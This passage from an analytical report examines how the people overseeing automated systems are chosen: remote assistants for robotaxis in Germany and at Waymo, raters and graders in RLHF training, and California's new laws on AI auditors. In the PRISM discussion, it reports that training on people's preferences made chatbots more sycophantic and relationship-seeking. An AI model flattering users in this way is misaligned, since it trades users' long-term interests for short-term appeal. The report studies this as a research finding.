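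The criteria are therefore public, and most are verifiable. An official can read a degree certificate and count penalty points, though a clean record is only limited evidence of good character. The manufacturer's training is the requirement closest to the actual job, but it is also the weakest, because the manufacturer decides who has passed. The manufacturer wants to sell cars, so it has little reason to fail the people its customers need to operate them.

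Bitkom suggests that authorities should retrieve the register extracts themselves instead of asking keepers and supervisors for them. It presents this as a way to reduce paperwork, but the change would also make the vetting harder to cheat.

The paper's larger proposal is to let an organisation act as the technical supervisor, with employees carrying out the duties on its behalf. The proposal is modelled on the United Kingdom's "no user in charge" operators, which can be licensed under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. This suits a fleet that runs day and night, since no individual can always be on duty. It would also return the choice of individuals to the employer, as under the AI Act, unless the licence specifies who may do the work.

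California regulates the training of remote staff. Zoox, another robotaxi company, told Senator Edward J. Markey that its training meets the requirements of the state's Department of Motor Vehicles. There are no federal standards for remote assistance, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Markey's office on the companies' answers. Federal regulators can still impose conditions in individual cases. The federal exemption for Zoox's vehicles permits remote guidance and sets training and reporting requirements.

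### The dispute over Waymo's staff in the Philippines

Markey, a Democrat, wrote to the seven companies on 3 February 2026. At a Senate hearing the next day, Waymo disclosed that some of its remote assistants worked in the Philippines. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reported that Buddy Carter, a Republican member of the House, had raised the same concern.

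Waymo said on 17 February that about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of around 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. Roughly half were in Arizona and Michigan, and the other half were in two Philippine cities, where Waymo supervises them together with contractors. Only staff in the United States handled collisions and other complex emergencies.

The Philippine assistants need a valid Philippine driving licence and upper-intermediate English (level B2 on the European scale). Waymo requires applicants to have at least five years of clean driving history and to pass a criminal background check, a drug test, and assessments of colour vision and spatial recognition. They must then pass a certification test for each type of request before handling live ones. The software gives assistants access only to the tools they are certified to use, and they cannot change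 that setting. Waymo says it withdraws an assistant's certificate immediately after a mistake and requires retraining before the assistant can return.

These requirements differ from the German ones mainly in what they leave out and how often they test.

| | Technical qualification | Driving licence | Test of practical skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| German supervisor | Engineering degree or technician's qualification | For the class of vehicle | None specified beyond completing the manufacturer's training |
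| German deputy | None, but three years' experience | Only to drive or approve manoeuvres | At least once a year, with simulated malfunctions |
| Waymo assistant in the Philippines | None mentioned | Philippine | For each type of request, with recertification training every six months |
| Tesla remote operator | None mentioned | US, held for at least three years | Simulated cases scored by a team lead |

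Markey's office objected that, of the seven companies, only Waymo used assistants abroad and only Waymo had a substantial share of assistants without a US licence. It argued that a foreign licence is no substitute, because the rules of the road differ. It also objected to the longer connection delay and to the risk that foreign rather than American laws would govern security and data protection.

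Waymo had addressed much of this in February. It said that it trained the Philippine assistants in local road rules, that all its assistants gave advice but did not drive, and that its software could reject bad advice. Its public statement *Advice, not control* (2026) again stressed that it vets the assistants thoroughly.

The objection about licences is partly right, since someone who has only driven in Manila may not know when American drivers must stop for a school bus. But a US licence is an imperfect test of that knowledge, because traffic rules vary between states and an assistant in Michigan may be helping a car in California. A licence also requires the physical ability to drive, which an assistant doesn't need. Motional, another of the seven companies, employs a few remote assistants who cannot get a licence because of a physical disability. An independent exam on the traffic rules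 of each city served would address Markey's concern more directly than requiring an American licence.

Delay seems to matter less for remote assistance than for remote driving. Waymo put the median one-way delay at about 150 milliseconds from its American centres and 250 from abroad. At 30 mph, a car travels about 1.3 metres in the extra 100 milliseconds, but more than 50 metres if the assistant takes four seconds to look and answer. A slow or hesitant assistant is therefore a bigger problem than a distant one, as long as she only gives advice. Markey's office cites a 2019 paper by Neumeier and colleagues as suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and acknowledges that no research has set a comparable limit for assistance.

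One incident casts doubt on whether the software will catch a remote assistant's mistakes. According to Markey, the National Transportation Safety Board found that a Waymo car relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant and illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. Markey's office asks whether the assistant held a US licence, whether the connection showed her an outdated picture, and why the car followed the advice. The office has no answers, so the incident doesn't show that a US licence would have helped.

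The companies' argument has a gap. If an assistant proposes a path and a cyclist rides into it, the car's sensors can detect the cyclist and the software can wait. But if the software cannot tell from the camera image whether a stop sign is out and asks an assistant, it has little basis for rejecting a wrong answer, so the check on the assistant would be weakest when the car most needs her help.

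All seven companies refused to say how often their cars need help. Waymo called the figure a trade secret and argued that it isn't very informative, since the software resolves most requests before an assistant replies. That is a fair point about the raw number of requests, but Waymo also didn't say how often the software acted on an assistant's answer or how often that answer was wrong, which would be more useful to know.

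Senator Edward J. Markey's office announced that he would introduce a bill setting standards for the location and qualifications of remote assistants, for delays and for reporting.

### Does an engineering degree predict good interventions?

No published experiment appears to link remote supervisors' formal qualifications, such as the degree required in Germany or the driving licence required in the United States, to how quickly or correctly they intervene. Practice in Germany has not provided this evidence either. Bitkom says the move from trials to regular operation has stalled there, and under a test permit the supervisor has to be on site.

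Bitkom argues that a general academic degree isn't enough to show that someone can work safely with a particular driving system. It wants the law to set separate requirements for different tasks, such as helping the vehicle and talking to passengers or police. Its members would save money if they could hire people without degrees, and it offers no performance data for its claim that the present rule brings no measurable gain in safety. Still, the argument is plausible, because a course in thermodynamics doesn't teach anyone to recognise a police officer's hand signal in a grainy video. The German rule probably makes most sense for investigating why a car has stopped, and least for the quick judgements that assistants at the American companies make all day.

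Working conditions may matter as much as qualifications. Aurora's assistants work 12-hour shifts, while Tesla's typically do seven and a half hours of active work. May Mobility asks its staff before every shift whether they are rested and sober, and a manager also assesses them. The German ordinance sets detailed education requirements for supervisors, but its section on their suitability doesn't limit their hours.

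The companies already have much of the data that could settle the question. Waymo measures its assistants' correctness and handling time, and trains them on recordings of real events. At Tesla, trained staff audit a random selection of help requests to check whether the operator did the right thing. Neither company has published results. TÜV SÜD, a testing and certification company, audited Waymo's programme in 2025 and confirmed that its policies and practices followed an industry consortium's guidelines. In its description of the audit, Waymo says the auditors looked at training and daily operations, but doesn't mention any comparison of error rates between groups of assistants.

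Such a comparison would be fairly simple. Researchers could train people with and without engineering degrees, or with American and Philippine licences, in the same way and then show them the same recorded requests. They would have to measure speed and correctness together, because an assistant can reply faster by guessing, or more accurately by taking so long that the answer is useless. They should also concentrate on requests that the software could not settle itself, because easy cases would make everyone look competent.

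The study would need many answers, because mistakes are presumably rare. If one group gave wrong answers 1% of the time and the other 2%, researchers would need about 2,300 answers from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. In practice they would need more, because answers from the same person are not independent. But a request takes only seconds to answer, so a company with dozens of assistants could collect enough in a few days.

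Germany could start by giving supervisors the same practical test, with simulated malfunctions, that deputies without a degree must take every year. If an outside body published the results for both groups, the ministry could see whether the engineers did any better than the deputies.

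## Raters who judge the outputs of AI models

Raters score a chatbot's answers, and developers use those scores to train their models. A rater can therefore affect how the chatbot responds to everyone, whereas a remote assistant who gives a bad answer affects one car. The people who choose the raters also have some influence over how the model behaves.

### How a ranking becomes a training signal

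The standard method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI used it to turn its model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT:

1. Raters write good answers to sample requests, and the model learns to imitate them.
2. The model writes four to nine answers to each of many further requests, and a rater ranks them.
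3. OpenAI trains a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a score that predicts the rankings.
4. OpenAI trains the first model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

In the last step the reward model stands in for the raters. If it gives answers A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), its estimate of the probability that a rater prefers A is

1 ÷ (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))).

Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. If 70% of raters prefer A, the best fit gives A a lead of about 0.85, the natural logarithm of 70 ÷ 30. If only 30% of a different group preferred A, B would have the same lead, and the last step would push the model towards answers like B.

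To train InstructGPT's reward model, about 40 contractors ranked answers to some 33,000 requests, an average of more than 800 requests each. For most requests, OpenAI saved money by having only one contractor rank the answers, so nobody could outvote a rater with unusual views. OpenAI's researchers told raters to reward answers that admit uncertainty, and suspect that this is partly why InstructGPT hedges too much. For example, when asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could predict this accurately.

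### How OpenAI screened its raters

OpenAI found its contractors through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. It judged candidates on four things:

- *Flagging sensitive text.* The researchers marked which texts in a set could provoke strong negative feelings, for example because they were toxic, sexual or political. They then measured how often the candidate agreed with them.
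- *Ranking answers.* The candidate ranked several answers to real requests by quality, and the researchers compared her ranking with their own.
- *Writing.* The candidate answered a few delicate requests, and the researchers scored each answer from 1 to 7.
- *Self-assessment.* The candidate listed the topics and cultural groups for which she felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech. OpenAI wanted a team that could cover many groups, but said that it could not hire by demographic criteria for legal reasons.

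The researchers looked for about 75% agreement on the first two tests and an average of 6 on the third. They treated these cut-offs as soft and made the final choice subjectively, using anonymised results.

This procedure is circular if the aim is to find out what people want from a chatbot, because OpenAI asked people whom it had chosen partly for agreeing with its researchers. How much the cut-off filters out dissenting opinions depends on how many of the test cases are contested. Suppose a candidate agrees with the researchers on every clear case and disagrees on every contested one. If 20 of 100 cases are contested, she scores 80% and passes, but if 30 are contested, she scores 70% and probably fails. OpenAI deliberately included sensitive material, on which reasonable people are most likely to disagree.

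Whether raters should be selected for their agreement with researchers depends on what the raters are for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes raters who extend the designers' own judgement, raters who supply evidence, and raters who have the authority to decide. It places InstructGPT in the first category. If OpenAI only wanted people to apply its standards to more answers than its researchers could read, agreement with the researchers was a sensible test. It would be a poor test for raters meant to show what users want, and a worse one for raters meant to decide on the public's behalf. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they had aligned the model to the preferences of their raters and themselves, and did not claim that these were the right people to align it to.

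There is little evidence on whether the screening worked. OpenAI hired a second group from the same suppliers without testing them, and had them evaluate the finished models. These unscreened raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the screened raters did. They also agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened group, so the screening doesn't seem to have increased agreement. It may still have helped, since people who notice subtle harms might disagree more about them. A direct test would compare models trained on each group's rankings, but the unscreened raters produced no training data.

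### Experts hired through contractors

AI companies have also spent billions of dollars to have professionals write detailed criteria for good work, according to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language feature whose title means "Their new job is teaching AI to replace them". The companies do this because a computer can check whether code runs but has no such test for a financial analysis or an advertisement. Someone who writes these criteria may have more influence than someone who ranks answers, because a single line, such as "advises the patient to see a doctor", can affect the score of every answer it is applied to.

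Mercor, which recruits these experts, hired more than 30,000 contractors in 2025, and its clients have included OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*. A dermatologist can earn up to $250 an hour and a poet up to $150. Applicants first have a video interview with an AI system, and the company says a small percentage must also share their screen to show their work.

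A male voice named Melvin interviewed a writer, whom 凤凰网 calls Katya, and asked specific questions about her CV. To take the job, she had to sign a contract, undergo a background check and install monitoring software on her computer. She then joined several hundred people who wrote sample questions, ideal answers and lists of criteria, which other workers reviewed. Her managers never told her whose AI she was training, and the project was cancelled within days. The offer for her next project arrived on a Sunday evening, and the induction began 45 minutes after she signed.

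These checks can confirm an applicant's identity and whether she works the hours she bills. The tracking software is also meant to catch contractors who use AI to critique the AI, which Mercor told Mint some had done. None of these checks shows whether a rater's judgements are good. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* reports that AI interviewers on such platforms analyse applicants' cadence, enunciation and pace as well as the technical depth of their answers, so an excellent chemist who speaks haltingly might do badly.

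Mercor claims to accept only 1% to 2% of applicants, but a company could achieve the same rate by choosing applicants at random, so the figure isn't evidence of good selection. According to Bianet, people with doctorates complain of being rejected without a clear reason. OpenAI at least published its tests and cut-offs afterwards. An applicant who doesn't know why an AI interviewer rejected her can hardly challenge the decision, and outsiders can't check whether the people the interviewer accepts are better raters.

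Once raters have started work, a developer can test their consistency by asking them the same question twice. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed highly inconsistent raters from existing data in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. They argue that many raters have no settled opinion on such questions and make one up when asked. That would justify removing inconsistent raters, but these raters' errors leaned in particular directions, so whoever sets the consistency threshold also influences what the model learns to treat as harmful.

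Working conditions may affect judgements too. A contractor told Bianet that her client drastically cut the time allowed for each task and withheld pay for tasks that took longer. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes that raters' psychological state leaves traces in the models they train. Nobody has properly tested this hypothesis yet, but a rater who loses pay for reading carefully seems unlikely to keep doing it.

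### AI systems as graders

AI models are doing a growing share of the grading, according to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*. They are cheap and fast, but a developer must still choose the model and its instructions. If the developer picks the model that agrees most with its own staff, the choice is circular in the same way as OpenAI's screening, and no human raters remain to object. A grader can also pass on its biases to the model it helps train, and that model may later grade others.

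*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared human raters with AI imitations of them. In the experiment, 530 people from 52 countries talked to four chatbots without knowing which was which, and OpenAI's GPT-4o played each of these people in the same task. The imitations ranked the four chatbots in roughly the right order overall. They were far worse at predicting what a particular person would prefer, even allowing for people's own inconsistency. They were also much more alike than the real participants, and more strongly influenced by the position of an answer.

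AI graders may therefore be adequate for finding out which of two models is more popular, but they are a poor substitute for asking people with minority views. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) reports that telling a model to answer as a member of a demographic group often fails for the groups the method is meant to represent.

### Choosing a jury

When raters disagree, developers usually go with the majority, so in effect the largest group of raters decides, even if nobody intended it. Ouyang and colleagues suggested that raters from a minority should perhaps count for more when a text mainly affects that minority.

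Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, developed a way to do this openly. They used a dataset of 107,620 social media comments, each of which five people had rated from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). Any two raters disagreed about 36% of the time on whether a comment was toxic at all. Jury learning works like this:

1. The model learns from the ratings how each of the 17,280 raters tends to judge comments, using both her past ratings and what she has said about herself, such as her gender, race and politics.
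2. The developer specifies a jury, for example six women and six men, with equal numbers of Black, white, Hispanic and Asian jurors.
3. The system draws 100 juries that fit this description from the pool of raters.
4. For each new comment, it predicts how every juror would rate it and averages the predictions within each jury.
5. The median of the 100 averages is the verdict. The system also shows how often the juries disagreed.

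The jurors never see the new comment, so the method depends on predicting their ratings accurately. Its predictions for individual raters were off by an average of 0.61 points on the five-point scale, compared with 0.90 for a standard system that makes the same prediction for everyone. The improvement was largest for groups that the standard system predicted badly. For Black raters, the error fell from 1.12 to 0.65.

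Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to each put together a twelve-person jury for an imaginary platform. On average, the 16 usable juries had 2.9 times as many non-white members and 31.5 times as many non-binary members as the original pool of raters would have supplied. Their verdicts on whether a comment was toxic differed from the standard system's in an average of 13.6% of cases, mostly on comments that had also divided the original raters.

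The comparison behind this figure changed both whose views counted and the model that predicted them, so some verdicts might have flipped even if the moderators had kept the original mix of raters. There was also no agreed answer to compare the new verdicts with, so the figure doesn't show that they were better. But with a jury, the developer has to state whose judgement counts, and critics can then dispute that choice.

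### Ten raters and two opposite verdicts

Suppose a chatbot makes a joke about stuttering and ten raters judge whether it is offensive. Four of them stutter, and three of these four find the joke offensive. Only one of the other six does. Under majority vote, the joke counts as acceptable by six to four.

Now suppose that a jury of five decides by majority. The developer fixes how many jurors stutter, and a draw determines which individuals serve.

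| Jurors who stutter | Other jurors | Possible juries that find the joke offensive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0% |
| 2 | 3 | 25% |
| 3 | 2 | 50% |
| 4 | 1 | 100% |

The same ten opinions can give the developer opposite verdicts, depending on how many jurors stutter. If one does, at most two jurors can vote against the joke, so every possible jury accepts it. If four do, at least three jurors vote against it, so every possible jury rejects it.

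In the two middle rows, the outcome also depends on which jurors are drawn. With three jurors who stutter, either verdict is about equally likely. A developer seeing this split could send the case to a human moderator instead of treating the verdict as settled.

We can't tell from the example which jury is right. There is a good argument for giving more seats to people who have been the target of such jokes, but someone else might argue that they shouldn't decide alone what everybody may laugh about. Neither argument applies to a factual question, such as whether a drug interacts with alcohol. A developer should choose raters for factual questions by testing what they know, however diverse or uniform the resulting group is.

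### How much depends on who is asked?

Raters probably differ most when they talk about values and controversial subjects. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries and had them rate answers from 21 models, mostly in conversations about such topics. The models' ranking varied with the participants' location. For example, Mistral-7b rose seven places among participants in Africa, while llama-7b fell seven places among those in Asia. Some of this may be chance, because the rankings also changed a lot between random samples of 100 participants.

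The researchers then let different groups of participants choose a model for everyone. Groups of 100 men tended to choose models that suited other people less well than those chosen by a representative group. Groups of 100 white Americans seemed to choose slightly better for the American population as a whole than representative groups of the same size. But non-white Americans were worse off, so an average can hide a minority's losses. Small groups were also more likely to choose poorly, which is a reason to worry about teams as small as OpenAI's, which had 40 people.

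When Americans saw the model most popular among them beside three others, it was their favourite 45% of the time. That is well above the 25% expected by chance, but still less than half.

The 530 people in the 2026 experiment had all taken part in PRISM two years earlier, and Kirk and colleagues used the PRISM ratings to train new models. Participants preferred a model trained on everyone's pooled ratings to an off-the-shelf one, but tailoring the model to each person's own ratings added little. This suggests that a developer can get most of the benefit by recruiting a varied group and pooling its ratings. But training on people's preferences also made the models more sycophantic and more likely to build a relationship with the user. These traits appeal to people in short conversations but may do harm in the long run. Recruiting a more diverse group of raters would not solve that problem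 if nearly everybody enjoys flattery.

Other studies disagree about how much demographic groups differ. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, asked 1,095 Americans and Germans to rate answers on gender-related topics. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did, and models trained on different groups' ratings behaved differently. The method of handling disagreement had a larger effect, with training on all the individual ratings reducing toxicity about 53% more than training on the majority's ratings. By contrast, in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), 550 raters chose the better action in everyday scenarios, and their preferences were much the same across nationalities, ages and genders. Group differences probably depend on the question, so a developer would have to measure them for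 its own task before deciding whether to reserve places for particular groups.

Diverse raters also need diverse answers to choose from. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) surveyed nationally representative samples in five countries and found wide differences in values within each. Ali and colleagues cite research showing that 21 leading models vary much less in their answers than people do in their preferences. A rater who prefers a more traditional or more secular answer cannot reward it if the model never writes one.

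### Do quotas turn people into spokesmen?

Reserving seats for women or Black jurors seems to assume that a Black woman will say what Black women think. Critics call this an ecological fallacy, the mistake of inferring an individual's views from the average of her group. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) tested whether demographic information helps predict how individuals label toxic content. It did not significantly improve models that already learned from each person's labels. *You Are What You Annotate* (2023) found that raters from the same group often contradict each other. For instance, being Muslim did not determine how a rater judged Brexit-related posts that might contain hatred of Muslims.

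Ali and colleagues also found little agreement within groups. When white, Black, liberal, conservative, male and female raters judged toxicity, agreement within each group was between 0.33 and 0.44, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Some projects ask raters to speak for a demographic group. *STAR* (2024), a project that looks for harmful behaviour in chatbots, sent some conversations to raters of a particular race or gender and asked them to judge "from the perspective of" that group. This is awkward for a rater, who may know only her own views.

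Jury learning doesn't require this. Gordon and colleagues reply that their system models individuals and shows the developer how much the members of a group disagree. In the example above, one of the four raters who stutter likes the joke, and he may be drawn for the jury and vote that way. Reserving seats only requires that groups differ on average, which they sometimes do even if group membership poorly predicts an individual's views. In *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026), white and non-white raters formed distinct clusters in how they labelled hate speech.

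The error rates from jury learning partly support both sides. Knowing only a rater's groups reduced the average error from 0.90 to 0.81, while knowing the individual as well reduced it to 0.61. Group membership accounts for less than a third of the total improvement. It seems reasonable to use quotas to keep a group from being left out, but not to treat one juror's vote as the group's opinion. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) adds that predicting what a minority thinks is no substitute for recruiting enough of its members. If it were, a developer could fill half a jury with simulated members of a group while paying very few real ones.

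The reply does not settle which groups should get seats. A developer could reserve them for religious people, parents or those who have experienced harassment, but each choice would leave someone out. It could also avoid demographic categories by looking at how people have rated in the past, as X does with the volunteers who rate its notes, or by drawing names at random. Gordon and colleagues propose that developers publish the composition of their juries so that people affected by the verdicts can contest it, much as lawyers can challenge the exclusion of a juror in an American court. They also warn that a platform, which decides who sits on its jury, could use the jury to avoid blame for unpopular decisions, and they insist that the platform should remain accountable for those decisions.

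## Outside auditors and California's register

Developers choose their own raters because rating is part of making the product. An outside auditor checks a system, or the company behind it, on behalf of people who cannot look inside, such as regulators, customers and courts. If the auditor depends on the company she checks, those people may rely on an approval that doesn't protect them.

On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills about who may audit AI systems. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. SB 813 lets the state designate some auditors as independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that have shown expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems.

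Neither law requires companies to hire an auditor. As of July 2026, no other California law required an independent audit of an AI system either, according to *SB 813* (2026), an analysis written for lawmakers by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Earlier versions of several bills would have required one, including SB 53, the state's 2025 law on the most advanced models. The committee concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of rules on who may audit, by what standards, and how to keep auditors competent and independent.

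### What an auditor must show to register

The state's Government Operations Agency must open the register by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. The act defines a covered audit as one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs in order to comply with state law. A firm that checks whether a chatbot company follows a Californian safety rule would have to register, but one that tests the same chatbot's accuracy for an investor probably would not. The news organisation CalMatters reproduces the final act and its drafts in *AB 1405* (2026).

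To register, an auditor must give the agency:

- its business name and contact details;
- a list of the Californian laws under which it audits;
- any relevant certificates or accreditations it holds;
- a description of itself and its services in at most 500 words;
- a standard operating procedure, which names the standards it applies and describes the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate, reliable or valid.

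The agency publishes this information, but the act doesn't require it to test anyone. Auditors need no exam, degree or minimum experience, and a firm without any certificates could leave that entry blank. A registered firm must make sure that the people it assigns to an audit have the necessary knowledge and skills between them, so the firm judges its own competence. The agency must state prominently that registration is not an endorsement.

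Anyone can read these requirements in advance, but outsiders can verify only the easy ones. They can confirm a certificate with the body that issued it. It is harder for them to establish whether a firm's test for bias works, because the firm may redact trade secrets from its operating procedure. An earlier draft of AB 1405 required enough detail for a third party to assess whether the audits met recognised industry standards, along with documents to support any claims about accuracy. The final act requires only references to the standards and a description of the basis for the claims.

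The agency could still introduce a test, because the act lets it adopt further professional standards, including on competence. In 2025 the agency estimated that an earlier version of the scheme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). Registration fees cannot exceed the reasonable cost of running the scheme. If 100 auditors registered and their fees covered the whole estimate, each would pay an average of $50,000 to $100,000 a year. A large firm could afford this, but a small non-profit research group might not. The agency may set lower fees, and the final scheme may cost less.

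### Complaints and removal

Any individual can report a registered auditor's misconduct on the agency's website. The agency must keep these reports for as long as the auditor stays registered and for ten years afterwards, and share them with other state bodies when enforcement requires it. It isn't required to publish them, so a company looking for an auditor may never learn of them.

The agency may investigate after a complaint. If it finds a violation of the act, it can remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General. It must first explain its reasons in writing and give the auditor a chance to fix the problem or contest the removal. Since registration is compulsory, a removed firm can no longer sell covered audits in California.

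This is a strong sanction if someone notices the bad audit. The client is unlikely to complain that its auditor was too lenient. The auditor's employees are better placed to report one, and the act forbids the auditor from silencing them or retaliating against them if they have reasonable cause to report a violation. Auditors must also keep the documents behind their results for at least ten years, which would help an investigator reconstruct what happened. But the act does not require the agency to repeat a sample of audits and compare the results.

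### Moving between auditor and client

An auditor may not conduct a covered audit if it has a financial, business or employment tie to the client that could reasonably be expected to impair its independence. A reasonable fee for the audit does not count as such a tie. An auditor also may not evaluate its own work, so a consultancy that designed a company's safety controls can't audit them the next year.

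The first drafts of the bill barred an auditor from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. In 2025, lawmakers extended the bar to the 12 months before the audit. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405* describes this as one of several changes that further restrict the revolving door. The final act is looser than these drafts in most respects.

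| | Earlier draft | Final act |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months before the audit | The auditor may not have been employed by the client | A firm may not assign anyone who held a job with the client that involved material responsibility for, or participation in, the subject of the audit |
| During the audit | No separate rule on job offers | The individual may not seek, negotiate or accept a job with the client |
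| 12 months after the audit | The auditor may not accept a job with the client | No bar |

The official summary of the final act mentions the ban during the audit but not the narrower rule about former employees.

The final rules allow an auditor to apply for a job with a client days after signing a favourable report, even if she hoped for the job while writing it. The new ban on negotiating does stop her from spending the audit arranging a job that starts 13 months later, which the earlier draft allowed.

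One argument for leaving out the longer ban is that few people know how to audit advanced AI systems, and some would turn the work down if every audit barred them from working for a possible employer for a year. A compromise would keep the ban only for the person who leads the audit and signs the report, since that person's judgement matters most.

The act also lets an auditor serve the same client year after year, though Laux recommends rotation. A company whose system changes completely within two years loses less by rotating auditors than one with stable software, because the old auditor's knowledge goes out of date anyway.

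### The exemption for accountants

Licensed accountants and accounting firms must register too, but they largely follow their own profession's rules. The act treats accountants as meeting its independence rules, including those on moving between auditor and client, if they comply with California's accountancy law and with the ethical code and standards of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. They also have more freedom in how they write their reports, as long as they cover the required subject matter.

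The agency also handles complaints about accountants differently. If it decides that an accountant in good standing has violated the act, it notifies her and the California Board of Accountancy, which licenses accountants. The board then investigates and tells the agency what it found and did. The act doesn't specify whether the agency could still remove her from the AI register if the board took no action.

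The exemption is easier to justify on grounds of integrity than of competence. Accountants already answer to a board that can discipline them, while a new AI testing company may have no comparable body above it. But an accounting licence doesn't show that its holder can tell whether a language model will help a user make a weapon. The profession's code requires accountants to be competent for the work they accept, but they make the initial judgement themselves. Accounting firms can gain business from the exemption, so their assurances about it should carry little weight.

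In a letter opposing AB 1405, quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology associations argued that it is even more important for auditors to be certified professionals, bound by standards and liable for misconduct, than to come from outside. They also called the existing market for AI audits virtually non-existent. These groups represent companies that might have to undergo audits, so they benefit from demanding conditions that nobody can yet meet. Their point about certification is still a good one, and the final act addresses it only for accountants.

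### How California will designate IVOs

SB 813 became law without the protection from lawsuits that AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* mainly discusses. That essay was written before the signing and reports that the bill failed. In an early draft, a developer sued over an injury could use its model's certificate as a defence. A later draft replaced this with a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could try to rebut. Under the final act, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a court may treat an audit as relevant but not conclusive evidence.

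By 1 January 2028, the Government Operations Agency must write and publish the criteria for becoming an IVO. Applicants will have to submit their qualifications, the methods and benchmarks they propose to use, and documents that let the agency check what they have written. The agency must at least consider whether an applicant:

- can assess the risks of an AI system and identify suitable metrics and methods;
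- employs or engages people with enough technical expertise;
- identifies and manages its conflicts of interest;
- is free from the assessed company's control and doesn't depend on it for operations or management.

This is closer to real vetting than AB 1405, because an official compares evidence with a published criterion before the state recognises anyone. How demanding it is will depend on what counts as "enough" expertise. The act allows the agency to ask applicants to find faults it has planted in a test model, or to judge them by the number of doctorates they hold.

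The agency must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know the technology, but they will help write the criteria for the people who assess their employers. Including competitors makes it harder for one company to tailor the criteria to itself, but does little to counter interests that all the companies share, such as avoiding expensive tests. Until the summer of 2026, the bill would have given the job to a new seven-member commission. The Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people could not possibly have the expertise to set standards for every industry that uses AI. The final act drops the commission.

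The company under assessment may pay the IVO at reasonable market rates, as long as neither the payment nor its amount depends on the result. Designation has no fixed term, although an early draft gave similar organisations renewable three-year terms. The agency must write procedures for suspending or ending a designation that take account of failures to follow appropriate standards, false statements, conflicts of interest, poor documentation, cybersecurity lapses, and conduct that casts reasonable doubt on an IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence. Each IVO must also report every year on its methods and on changes in its funding that could affect its independence.

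*Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, describes the framework as voluntary. The framework takes effect on 1 January 2027, but no IVO can apply until the agency has written the rules. A cautious developer may hire an IVO to reassure customers or to have evidence in a future lawsuit, but the framework doesn't require a reckless developer to hire one.

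### Who picks the auditor elsewhere

The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026) lets the state's Department of Consumer Protection approve up to five IVOs for a pilot that will run from July 2027 to June 2030. Each applicant must list the risks it will check for, propose how to define an acceptable level of each, and name the metrics and target levels it will use. Applicants therefore help write the standard the state will later judge them by, though the department must agree on minimum standards with every IVO it approves.

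Developers then decide whether to seek verification and from which IVO, which could reward leniency. Suppose one IVO accepts a one in 10,000 chance of a certain harm and another accepts one in 1,000. A developer that wants a certificate quickly will prefer the second, unless the department makes both IVOs use the same limit or customers know the difference. A developer can use the certificate as evidence against a private party that sues over an injury or property damage within the IVO's approved scope, but not against the state.

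Connecticut's commissioner may suspend or revoke an IVO's approval if a verified model causes the kind of harm the IVO was supposed to guard against and this reveals a material deficiency in the IVO's methods. This ground for removal would have been a useful addition to California's list, which doesn't mention harm caused by a system the IVO has assessed.

Illinois took a different approach in SB 315, which would require developers of large models with annual revenue above $500 million to hire an outside auditor every year to check their compliance with the bill. According to the July analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the auditors would have to follow generally accepted auditing standards, name everyone involved, and disclose conflicts of interest. The analysis does not mention a state licence. At that time, the Illinois legislature had passed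 the bill and Governor JB Pritzker had signalled that he would sign it.

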